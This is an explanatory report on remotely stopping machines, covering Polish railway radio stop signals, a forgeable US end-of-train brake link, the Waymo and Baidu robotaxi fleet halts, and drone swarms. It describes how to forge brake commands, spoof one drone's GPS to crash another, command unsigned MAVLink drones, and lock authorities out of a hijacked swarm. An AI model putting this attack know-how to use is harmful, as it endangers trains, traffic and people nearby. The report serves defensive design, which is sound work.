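PKP PLK is replacing its analogue radio with GSM-R, a digital standard for railways. GSM-R began full service on the first lines, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, in December 2025. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced eleven more sections, with full service from 8 March 2026, which would bring the total to about 1,500 kilometres. The company says GSM-R protects against eavesdropping and interference and greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. According to Developing Telecoms, the contractors planned to begin testing it on the Central Railway Line, another major route, in August 2026.

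Most Polish lines lie outside those 1,500 kilometres. A train that also runs on unconverted lines still needs the old radio, so converting a line helps only if the train ignores the old signal there.

A digital network can also fail as a whole. On the evening of 23 June 2026, Germany's railway had to halt every train in the country because of a fault in its communications system. AP's *Trains across Germany halted for hours by communication system outage* (2026) reports that the operator, Deutsche Bahn, took nearly two and a half hours to announce that it had solved the problem. Majumdar and Dockery (2026), in *Trains resume after radio issue resolved, Deutsche Bahn says*, describe a "technical meltdown" and mention no intruder. The interruption lasted about as long as the one near Szczecin but affected the whole country.

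### The brake command at the end of American trains

Strangers can also forge a brake command on American freight trains, though what makes this possible is different. A device on the last wagon reports by radio to a unit in the locomotive, a job once done by a crew in a separate wagon, the caboose. The device can also receive an order to apply the brakes at the rear of the train.

In July 2025 the American cyber security agency CISA disclosed a flaw in this radio link, CVE-2025-1727. The link protects its messages only with a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means that noise has damaged the message.

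A simplified example shows why a checksum doesn't authenticate a message. Suppose the message is three digits and the checksum is the last digit of their sum. The message 4-7-2 adds up to 13, so the sender attaches a 3. If noise turns the 7 into a 1, the digits add up to 7, which doesn't match the 3, and the receiver discards the message. But a forger can send 9-9-2, which adds up to 20, and attach a 0. The receiver accepts the forgery because the checksum is correct. Computing an authentication tag also requires a secret key, which the forger doesn't have.

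CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that forged commands could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. Because a false order to brake can do harm, a stop signal that anyone can send is tolerable only on a machine that can still brake safely after someone has abused the signal.

Experts disagree about the size of the danger. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, says an attacker could control a train's brakes from far away with equipment costing less than $500, and could shut down the entire national railway. Chris Butera of CISA replied that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and detailed knowledge of the protocol. He said widespread attacks would be hard without many people spread across the country. CISA knows of no attack that has used the flaw. In Poland, hundreds of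 false signals a year caused only local delays, which supports Butera's point about scale. The Polish cases also show that such an attack can take little skill once instructions are public, although the American link is more complicated than Radio-Stop.

The industry had known about the weakness for two decades. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports Smith's account that someone first told the Association of American Railroads (AAR) about it in 2005. Smith found it independently in 2012. He says the AAR wanted proof from a real railway, which was hard to provide without endangering a train. The AAR publicly disputed his claims in 2016. Eric Reuter, the second researcher, presented the technical details at a hacker conference in 2018, and Smith submitted his findings again in 2024.

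The AAR is now pursuing new equipment. About 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 end-of-train devices need an upgrade, which the industry expected to begin in 2026. Smith said the new system would not be ready until 2027, according to SC Media's *CISA US train braking system flaw threatens derailment*. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix for the existing devices because the weakness is in the shared protocol. Any device that still accepts the old messages during the changeover will remain vulnerable to forged ones.

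Only the driver at the front needs to brake the rear of the train, so safety doesn't require this link to be open. The railway could pair the two devices with a secret key to shut out everyone else. Radio-Stop is harder to secure because anyone who sees danger may need to send it.

### Open or authenticated

Suppose a track worker sees a lorry stuck on a level crossing with a train a minute away. With an open signal, any working radio of the right kind will stop the train. The worker does not have to log in or reach a control room, and it doesn't matter which company owns the train. An authenticated signal fails if the worker's radio has no valid key, for example because the key has expired, or if the train has not received the latest list of keys.

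A large railway that struggles with identification numbers and training will probably also issue some keys late or to the wrong radios. In November 2020 PKP PLK told its regional branches to have a contractor check whether the radios in its signal boxes had identification numbers. NIK also found that 23 of 31 workers on the Kraków rescue train, and nine of 21 in Zielona Góra, had no training in using the radio equipment.

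The false signals in NIK's report caused about 19 hours of train delay a year. As a rough illustration, if staff sent 200 genuine stop signals a year and authentication made 1% of them fail, trains would fail to stop in two emergencies a year. Few people would accept that to avoid at most 19 hours of delay.

But this calculation leaves out a determined attacker. Several people with radios could halt trains along a military supply route every night, which would do far more damage than the pranks did. Frequent false alarms also teach drivers and controllers to assume that the next alarm is false. The sender can also frighten the public without hurting anyone, as happened when someone broadcast the Russian anthem near Szczecin. The case for authentication is therefore stronger when deliberate attacks are more likely and the railway manages its keys well.

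A fleet of delivery robots would probably face more abuse than a railway, because thousands of people pass the robots each day and stopping one looks harmless. A competitor could also halt the whole fleet at lunchtime. But a pedestrian in front of a robot is even less likely than a track worker to hold a valid key.

### Designs in between

One compromise is to obey every stop signal but record who sent it. PKP PLK has tried this with the identification numbers. If an alarm arrives without a number, staff check whether the locomotives in range have their numbers. If a train company's employee misused the signal, they ask the company for an explanation. This can deter railway staff, but an outsider's radio has no number to trace. If radios send their numbers without cryptographic proof, an outsider could also copy one and put the blame on someone else. Recording senders also does not seem to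 have reduced the total, which fell slightly in 2021 and then rose again.

Another design lets anyone stop the machine but requires a verified order to restart it. This suits a hijacked fleet, since the hijacker can't simply cancel the stop. It works less well against a prankster, because each false signal holds the machine until someone with a key has investigated, and the prankster can then send another. The control room could tell the machine to ignore unverified stop signals for ten minutes, but the machine would then also ignore any sent in a real emergency during that time.

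The stop can instead expire unless a verified sender confirms it. An open signal might halt a train for three minutes while the control room tries to find out what has happened. If nobody confirms the danger, the driver continues slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle that comes into view. This limits the delay from each false signal while still letting any witness stop a train immediately. It is less suitable for machines without a driver, which would need to detect automatically whether the way is clear.

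The last option is to let anyone halt nearby machines, with a button or a short-range signal, but require a signed order to halt a whole city's fleet. This seems the best combination for robots, because a pedestrian needs to stop only the robot in front of them, and the people who need to stop all the robots are few enough to be given keys. The Vision 60's open emergency stop would fit this design if the same network did not also let strangers steer the robot.

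### A receiver wired to the brakes

Radio-Stop does well on all three measures of a stop order, which are the shares of trains that receive it, accept it and comply. The signal reaches every train in range whose receiver is on. Almost all of those trains accept it because the receiver checks nothing except the signal itself. Most then comply because the receiver acts on the brakes without waiting for a computer to decide whether to stop. On that Sunday in Podlaskie, the same signal stopped both passenger and freight trains.

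The receiver's simplicity protects it too. It has one task, listens all the time and needs no account on a server. To make trains ignore the signal, an intruder would have to tamper with the receiver or its wiring on each train. The false alarms have also tested the equipment, more than once a day on average.

Most robots receive the stop command through the same software that drives them, so altered firmware can block it. A Polish dispute shows that a vehicle's software can override its operators. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes 30 trains that were in working order but would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them. Hackers hired by the competitor found code that immobilised a train under certain conditions, such as spending more than ten days at a rival workshop's coordinates. The paper reports a suspicion that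 the manufacturer did this to win back maintenance work, but it does not report a court finding. Software that can block a driver's command to move could also block a command to stop, unless the brakes have a separate connection.

A robot could have such a connection. A small receiver with its own battery would control a switch in the cable between the main battery and the motors. The robot's computer could read the switch's position but not close it. On Serve Robotics' delivery robots, cutting the power would also apply the mechanical brake. To accept signed orders for a whole fleet, the receiver would need a chip that checks signatures, and nobody should be able to change that chip's software by radio. The maker would have to install all this before selling the robot, or recall the robot to add it.

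Even if the software cannot affect the circuit, someone with a screwdriver can bypass it, and perhaps a robot with arms can too. The circuit suits machines that are safe when they lose power, so it does not suit a drone in flight. Each transmitter also has a limited range, so halting a fleet across a country would take many transmitters or a satellite.

An intruder can also jam the stop signal. A robot that moves only while it receives a regular permission signal would halt when jammed. But a fault at the transmitter would stop every robot in range, much as the German outage stopped every train.

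## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once, 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi that stops suddenly has no signals behind it to keep other traffic away, as a halted train does. On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power failure. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China. Nobody has shown that either event was an attack, though Baidu has not published the cause of the Wuhan halt. Both show what a fleet-wide halt does to a city, whether the cause is a fault, a forged stop order or a defender's attempt to stop a rogue fleet.

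### San Francisco: too many requests for help

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits where it is until the worker answers. The worker gives advice but does not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

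The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's transport regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, some for ordinary reasons such as congestion. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, but someone had to fetch or manually move just over 60 cars. Three weeks before the filing, the company had refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KQED's *Is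 Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though only 829 cars had driven in the area.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the delay to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from the company. This may have happened in places, but a failed network could not have delivered a surge of requests, so overload better explains most of the delay.

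### How the queue grows

Waymo told the city that it had 70 remote operators for a fleet of about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose all 70 are free and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 70 requests a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an operator (300 ÷ 70 = 4.3). A one-third rise in requests is enough to cause this delay, even when every car is working as designed.

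The delay also continues after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 60 a minute, the queue shrinks by only ten cars a minute and takes another half hour to clear. A waiting car sends no further requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but it may block other cars that then need help too.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front has gone. Smith suspects that companies in this industry sort and assign such requests poorly, which would add to the delays caused by the staff shortage. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts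 over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

Dispatchers called the telephone line for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services.

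A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third car to make room for more engines. Seven of the city's buses and trams got stuck behind Waymos, one for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was much higher because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. But it admits that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout in its records.

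Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., yet the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to reach a depot or a parking place, in some cases presumably past more dark signals. Waymo's facilities had also begun to lose power that afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, the locations of blocked streets. At 8:24 p.m. she replied that every car had pulled over or was on its way back to base, adding that "given congestion pull over may be best at times". Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, describes the exchange.

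### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo has since set up an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about traffic signals that have lost power. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told a hearing in March that when the fleet gets this message, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One broadcast replaces thousands of individual answers, but it needs strong authentication because a forged message could make every car in a city less cautious at once.

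SFCTA, the county's transport authority, notes that Waymo also promised better training for its hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. The company would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity.

A California law passed in 2024 requires robotaxi companies, from 1 July 2026, to connect emergency services to a human operator within 30 seconds. The city asked the state to also make companies write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and revise them as their fleets grow.

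Three days after the 30-second rule took effect, robotaxis stalled again in the crowds at the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Some reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Lurie then asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and share live data with the city. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards with a similar aim.

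### Wuhan: standing still on the ring roads

Police in Wuhan received the first calls at about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March. Cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 had stopped. Some drivers ran into the back of the stationary cars, but the police reported no injuries.

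Passengers could open the doors from the inside, but some did not dare get out among the traffic and called the police. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. In 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, one passenger said that the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button, and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Another got through in seconds, and customer service told him that the network had failed and that he could leave the car.

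The cause remains unconfirmed. Police cited a "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) thought a fault in the driving software was also possible. The city's transport office promised to publish its findings, but 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs.

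If the commentary is right, a fail-stop design worked on a large scale in Wuhan, which would interest anyone who hopes to halt a rogue fleet by cutting its link. Even then, it is unclear how much of the fleet stopped. Caixin Global (2026) puts the local fleet at over 1,000 cars as of late 2024, about ten times the number reported stranded. The rest may have been parked, had a working link, or stopped without being reported.

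Baidu suspended the service throughout the city the next day. It returned to three outer districts in early August, and in one of them users waited a long time without getting a car. China's government stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which drive without a human ready to take over, and told local authorities to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires a car to respond sensibly using its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. According to an automated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), the incident also prompted a proposed road safety law that sets out duties for makers of driverless cars.

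### Stop, pull over or drive on

A car that loses its command channel can stop at once, pull over and then stop, or continue on its own. Stopping at once is the least demanding option because it requires only working brakes. For a single car with failing sensors, it may well be the safest choice, and other drivers can usually go around the car.

The danger grows with the number of cars. Suppose a city's main roads consist of 1,000 stretches, an ambulance has to drive along 20 of them, and the halted cars are scattered at random. One halted car has a 2% chance of being on the route. For *n* cars, the chance that the ambulance meets at least one is:

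1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 100 stopped cars, the ambulance has an 87% chance of meeting at least one. With 1,000, the chance is almost 100%, and the ambulance meets 20 on average. It could get past many of them, but one blocked street is enough to delay it by 40 minutes.

Pulling over reduces this risk considerably. If 95 of the 100 cars get out of the traffic, the ambulance's chance of meeting one of the other five is about 10%. To pull over, a car needs working sensors, working steering and a free space. At six metres each, 1,000 cars fill six kilometres of kerb. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blames regulators for requiring one. Smith would instead tighten the industry's definition. He says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in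 Level 3, the category that relies on a human to take over.

A car that keeps driving after it loses its link doesn't block the road, and it takes its passengers where they want to go. Waymo's record at the dark signals suggests that its cars can often do this, though the company has not published how many of the 7,000 crossings needed a confirmation. But nobody can remotely stop a car that drives on without a link, or a drone built to finish its mission when jammed. A time limit on driving without a link would help, as would a rule that the car parks at the end of its current trip.

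A car that has lost its link can't detect whether the others have lost theirs, so its designers have to choose a response that would still be acceptable if the whole fleet lost contact at once.

### A safe end state for each machine

A halt order should specify where and how each machine comes to rest. In a safe end state, the machine can wait for collection without endangering anyone. A robotaxi needs to be outside the traffic lanes, with its doors opening onto a safe place, and firefighters need a way to move it. On an elevated road, the nearest such place may be beyond the next exit. A delivery robot can wait on the pavement, but not halfway across a street.

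An operator can prepare for a stop order during normal service. Each car could store a route to the nearest suitable stopping place and update it as it drives, so that it needs no server when the order comes. In a warehouse that follows VDA's standard, the control system could make every stretch of route it releases end where a robot can wait without blocking anything. If the command channel still works, the operator can also send cars back to their depots in groups, as Waymo did, so that they don't all search for parking in the same streets.

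Clearing the cars after a bad halt takes far longer than the halt itself. If 20 crews each need half an hour per car, they remove 40 cars an hour and would take 25 hours to clear 1,000. Judging by the July fireworks, it would probably take even longer if the crews had to drive through the jam.

Hijacked cars may ignore an order to pull over. A separate receiver wired to the power supply, like the one suggested for delivery robots, would stop them anyway, but it would leave them wherever they coasted to a halt. The receiver could first pass on the order to pull over and cut the power two minutes later. Cars with intact software would then have time to park, while the hijacked ones would stop in the road. But a hijacked car at 50 km/h would travel another 1.7 kilometres in those two minutes. If the intruder is using the cars to run people over, the operator should cut the power at once and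 accept the blocked streets.

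## Drone swarms: false positions, false neighbours and lost links

A robotaxi stops in the road when its power is cut, but a drone falls. A drone swarm can also be harder to command than a robotaxi fleet, because it may have no central controller. Each drone instead adjusts its course to the positions its neighbours report. An intruder can therefore disturb the whole swarm through the synchronisation channel without giving an order.

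### Steering by the neighbours

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes four steps that each drone in a swarm repeats throughout the flight. The drone reads its sensors to find its position and speed, exchanges these figures with the other drones, calculates their distance and motion relative to itself, and works out its next move.

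Each move a drone makes has to take it towards its destination, avoid collisions and keep the formation together. The control software turns each of these aims into a push in some direction and adds the pushes up. A drone with a tree ahead and a neighbour drifting away is pushed away from the tree and towards the neighbour. The designers decide in advance how strong each push is. A strong push towards the neighbours keeps the formation tight but leaves the drone less able to avoid the tree.

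Most small drones rely on satellite signals for position, and many also rely on them for time. Losing those signals can be enough to bring the drones down. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong where jamming made 46 drones crash. Some drones also carry inertial sensors, which estimate position from the drone's own movements, but the estimate gets worse the longer the drone relies on it.

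### One false position and another drone's crash

Yao and colleagues studied attacks that spoof the satellite signals of a single drone, making its reported position wrong by five or ten metres. In one of their examples, five drones fly towards an obstacle that the fifth would normally avoid. The spoofed fourth drone drifts off course, away from the fifth. To restore the formation, the software then steers the fifth drone towards the fourth and into the obstacle.

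The cause of a crash is hard to trace because the drone that crashes has received only genuine satellite signals, while the spoofed one flies on undamaged. Most defences against spoofing ignore errors of less than ten metres because ordinary satellite positioning can be off by that much. Encrypting the messages between the drones doesn't help either, because the spoofed drone is a legitimate member of the swarm and sends the position it calculated from the false signals.

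The attacker needs to know the swarm's route, its control software and the location of the obstacle. Yao and colleagues did all their tests in a simulator, without wind, by altering the position readings in software. They built two search tools that designers can use to find weak points before a real flight. They ran the tools on swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones, with 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and position error. Without spoofing, none of the missions had a collision.

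The first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, models the swarm as a network and ranks the drones by their influence on the others. It pairs an influential drone with one that will pass close to the obstacle. It then repeatedly shifts the timing of the spoofing in whichever direction brings the second drone closer to a crash. With the Vicsek control algorithm, which others had already flown on 30 real drones, the tool found a successful attack in 48.8% of missions on average. With five drones and a ten-metre position error, it succeeded in 49% of missions, compared with 8% for a random search.

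SwarmFuzzGraph found no vulnerabilities in a second algorithm, Olfati-Saber, designed for exploring areas with many obstacles. Yao and colleagues explain that the tool's network misjudged which drones had influence in a swarm with a different structure, and that its step-by-step search could overshoot the right timing. A designer using only this tool might have concluded that Olfati-Saber was safe.

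The second tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, makes no assumptions about the swarm's structure. For each pair of drones, it simulates the mission once without spoofing and once with as much spoofing as possible. If the second drone passes the obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the other, some amount of spoofing in between should send it straight into the obstacle. The tool finds this amount by repeatedly halving the range. It succeeded in 60.2% of missions with Vicsek and 86.5% with Olfati-Saber, but took about four times as long as the first tool.

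| Drones | Position error | First tool, Vicsek | Second tool, Vicsek | Second tool, Olfati-Saber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| 10 | 5 m | 36% | 42% | 87% |
| 15 | 5 m | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| 5 | 10 m | 49% | 49% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 m | 59% | 65% | 99% |
| 15 | 10 m | 74% | 94% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of missions in which a tool found at least one way to disrupt the swarm. An attacker in the field cannot repeat the same flight until something works, so a real attack is presumably much less likely to succeed. The larger swarms did worse, but they were also more crowded because they started in the same limited space as the small ones, so wider spacing might protect them.

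Yao and colleagues advise designers to allow for false positions when they set the strength of each push, and to check satellite readings against other sensors. The check has to be fast, because an average of just over one second of spoofing was enough for an attack on the Olfati-Saber algorithm to succeed.

A defender could in principle use the same method against a rogue swarm, but it causes collisions without stopping the other drones, and the defender cannot choose where the wreckage lands.

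### Command links with signing switched off

An attacker doesn't need spoofing if the drones accept orders from anyone. Drones that use the MAVLink protocol may do so, because signing messages is optional. ArduPilot, one of the autopilots that use MAVLink, runs on more than a million vehicles, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026).

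PX4, another widely used autopilot, comes with message signing switched off. The drone then accepts every message, signed or not, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* explains that nothing on such a link distinguishes the rightful ground station from a stranger, who could reboot the drone, force it to land or make it crash.

This default entered the public databases of software flaws on 31 March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) lists only one affected version, a build for simulations, although its description applies to any MAVLink link without signing. An operator who checked only the version number could wrongly conclude that a fleet was safe. The remedy is to turn signing on, or to run the whole link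 over an encrypted connection that authenticates both ends.

According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, each signature is computed from the message, a timestamp and a secret key. The timestamps on each link must keep rising, which stops an intruder from replaying recorded orders. The signature is technically an authentication tag, created and checked with the same key, so one captured drone can expose every other drone that has that key.

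Even with message signing enabled, PX4 accepts some safety-critical messages unsigned. This is a reasonable compromise as long as those messages can only make a drone safer, like a railway stop signal that anyone can send.

The default setting helps anyone trying to stop a rogue swarm, because they can order the drones to land without a key. But PX4 allows signing to be switched on while a drone is running, so an intruder who has taken over the swarm could turn it on with a new key and shut out both the authorities and the rightful operator.

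Signing also doesn't protect against wrong orders or readings from a genuine source. Konapalli and colleagues point out that flight controllers generally treat commands and sensor data as trustworthy. A spoofed drone will sign its false position like any other message.

### Averaging with a liar in the swarm

Authentication cannot catch every false report, so researchers have looked for ways to keep a swarm working correctly when some of its members are false. Much of this work concerns consensus, the process by which the drones agree on a number such as a common speed or heading. In the simplest method, each drone repeatedly averages its own number with those it receives until the numbers match.

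Suppose five drones have to agree on a speed. Four honest ones start with 10, 10, 12 and 12 metres per second. The fifth is a liar, meaning a hijacked or faulty drone that reports false values, and it always reports 100. If every drone hears all the others, each honest drone gets:

(10 + 10 + 12 + 12 + 100) / 5 = 28.8

The four honest drones have more than doubled their speed in one round. They reach 43 in the second round and about 90 by the tenth. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) note in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that a single member can lead a whole network to any value this way, by never changing its own.

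The proposed remedy is a filter. The designer chooses a number F, the maximum number of drones reporting false values that the swarm should withstand. Each drone discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages the remaining values, including its own.

With F = 1, a drone holding 10 discards the 100. It has received nothing lower than 10, so it keeps the rest:

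(10 + 10 + 12 + 12) / 4 = 11

A drone holding 12 also discards the 100, along with one of the 10s, because a low value could also be false. It averages the remaining values, (10 + 12 + 12) / 3, and gets about 11.3. The gap between the honest drones has shrunk from 2 metres per second to a third of a metre per second. After a few more rounds they settle at 11.2, slightly above their true average of 11.

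The drones do not need to know which member is lying. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that with no more than F liars, the honest members' values always stay within their starting range, here 10 to 12. The liar can still shift the result within that range by reporting a plausible value. The filter is therefore of little use against the attack Yao and colleagues studied, because a position that is wrong by five metres need not be an extreme value.

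### How well connected the swarm has to be

The filter keeps the drones' values within a safe range, but it doesn't ensure that they agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each member hears everyone in its own group and two members of the other. If one group starts at 10 and the other at 12, and F is 2, each member discards the two values from the other group as extreme. The groups never agree, even though no member sends a false value.

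Whether the drones can agree therefore depends on how they are linked. LeBlanc and colleagues consider a fixed network with at most F members that send false values, each sending the same value to all its neighbours. They prove that the other members are certain to agree, whatever values they start with, if and only if the network is "(F + 1, F + 1)-robust".

To test this, take any two groups of drones that have no members in common. Count the drones that hear at least F + 1 others from outside their own group. The network is robust enough if, for every possible pair of groups, one of these statements is true:

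- every drone in one of the two groups counts
- at least F + 1 drones in the two groups together count

A drone may discard F values from outside its group, so it must receive at least F + 1 for any outside information to get through. F of the drones with that many outside connections may themselves send false values, so there must be at least F + 1 such drones.

If every drone hears every other, the condition is met as long as the liars are in the minority, so a swarm of 15 could withstand seven. Drones spread over a large area hear only those nearby, so they can withstand far fewer. The designer may also want to limit the number of liars near any one drone instead of in the whole swarm. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) gives a stricter condition that is sufficient in that case: in every pair of groups, at least one drone must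 hear 2F + 1 others from outside its group.

*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) cautions that such conditions may be hard for networks to meet in practice. Drones also move, so their links keep changing. A swarm that is robust in open air may stop being robust when a building separates half its members from the rest.

### Robots that vote out liars

The filter ignores robots that send false information but leaves them in the swarm. Strobel and colleagues developed a way to exclude them. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), including Strobel, describe that method and try to improve it in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. Both methods use a blockchain, a shared record that each robot keeps a copy of and that no single robot can secretly change.

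In the experiments, small wheeled robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate how much of it is white. Under the earlier method, a robot must deposit tokens to submit an estimate, and it earns tokens only if the estimate is within ten percentage points of the swarm's average. A robot that keeps reporting false values eventually runs out of tokens and can no longer take part.

Zakir and colleagues found two weaknesses when they simulated this method in a swarm that new robots can join. The ten-point limit is public, so a liar can report a value nine points below the average each time, earn its tokens and gradually drag the average down. The method also fails if half of the robots are liars at the start. They pull the average towards zero, and the swarm then rejects honest newcomers' estimates as too far from that average.

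The newer method replaces the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot lists suspects using its own private test, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots must submit a certain number of valid estimates before they can vote. Zakir and colleagues compared a requirement of ten with a requirement of one. They ran most of the tests on a simulated blockchain, described in *Toychain* (2024).

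The hardest test began with 12 honest robots. Every robot that joined later was dishonest, and two more joined each time the swarm removed one. When newcomers could vote after making one estimate, they voted out the honest robots and in some cases made up the entire swarm. When they had to make ten estimates first, the dishonest share still rose as high as 80% but fell below a third by the end. No new dishonest robots joined in the last 15 minutes of each run, which made that period easier for the swarm. In other tests, the robots also removed many honest members by mistake.

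Zakir and colleagues repeated a version of this test with eight real robots on one square metre of floor. The number of robots fell much as it had in the simulations, but the team made only one real run for each of four set-ups.

The method is probably too slow for drones. The swarm waits for five new entries in the shared record before it removes a robot, and the robots add an entry every 15 seconds at best, so removal takes at least 75 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 750 metres in that time. Removal also only excludes the drone from the swarm's decisions and does not make it land.

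### Why such a swarm resists the authorities too

None of these defences depends on why a member deviates from the rest. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which applies the filter to robots, classes as non-cooperative any robot that shares values it did not calculate by the agreed method. A police drone that joins a rogue swarm and reports a speed of zero to slow the others down would meet this definition.

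Suppose a police drone that reports a speed of zero replaces the liar in the example with F = 1. Each of the other four drones discards the zero because it is the lowest value, and they again settle on a speed between 10 and 12. The police cannot stop the swarm this way, because the guarantee that protects it from a hijacker also applies to their drone.

Two police drones would succeed, because each of the four drones in the swarm discards only one of the two zeros. In the first round, the drones flying at 10 metres per second slow to 8, and those at 12 slow to 8.8. After ten rounds, all four are flying below 1 metre per second. The police therefore need more drones than the swarm was designed to withstand, within range of the right members. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) works out when leaders can bring a network with this filter to a value they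 choose. A hijacker with the same number of drones could exploit the same weakness.

The rightful operator has this problem too. Suppose an intruder has taken over a swarm of 15 drones, and the operator regains control of three and orders them to slow down and land. If the swarm is well connected and F is 3 or more, the other 12 treat the three as faulty and keep flying. Peer-to-peer botnets, whose machines pass orders to each other without a central server, can be similarly hard to stop.

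The voting method would also work against the police. Any robots they introduced would have to submit ten valid estimates before they could vote, and the rest of the swarm could remove them as soon as they began to deviate. If the robots keep the shared record themselves, there is no outside server to shut down.

The solution is to keep the stop order out of the averaging and voting. Each drone could check a signed halt order on its own and obey it whatever its neighbours report. Zakir and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which people set the conditions for an emergency pause and the robots handle routine decisions within those rules. They stress that designers must build such powers in before deployment. Like the halt key for vehicles, a signed halt order works only if it reaches the drones and they still run software that carries it out.

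### Jamming in Ukraine and drones that need no radio

In the war in Ukraine, radio orders often fail to arrive because both armies jam command links and satellite signals along the front. Sharifi and colleagues explain why small drones are hard to protect from jamming. The most practical defence is to switch rapidly between radio channels, but some jammers can follow the switching. Antennas that block interference from one direction are usually too heavy for them. Some jammers transmit only when they detect a signal, which makes them harder to find.

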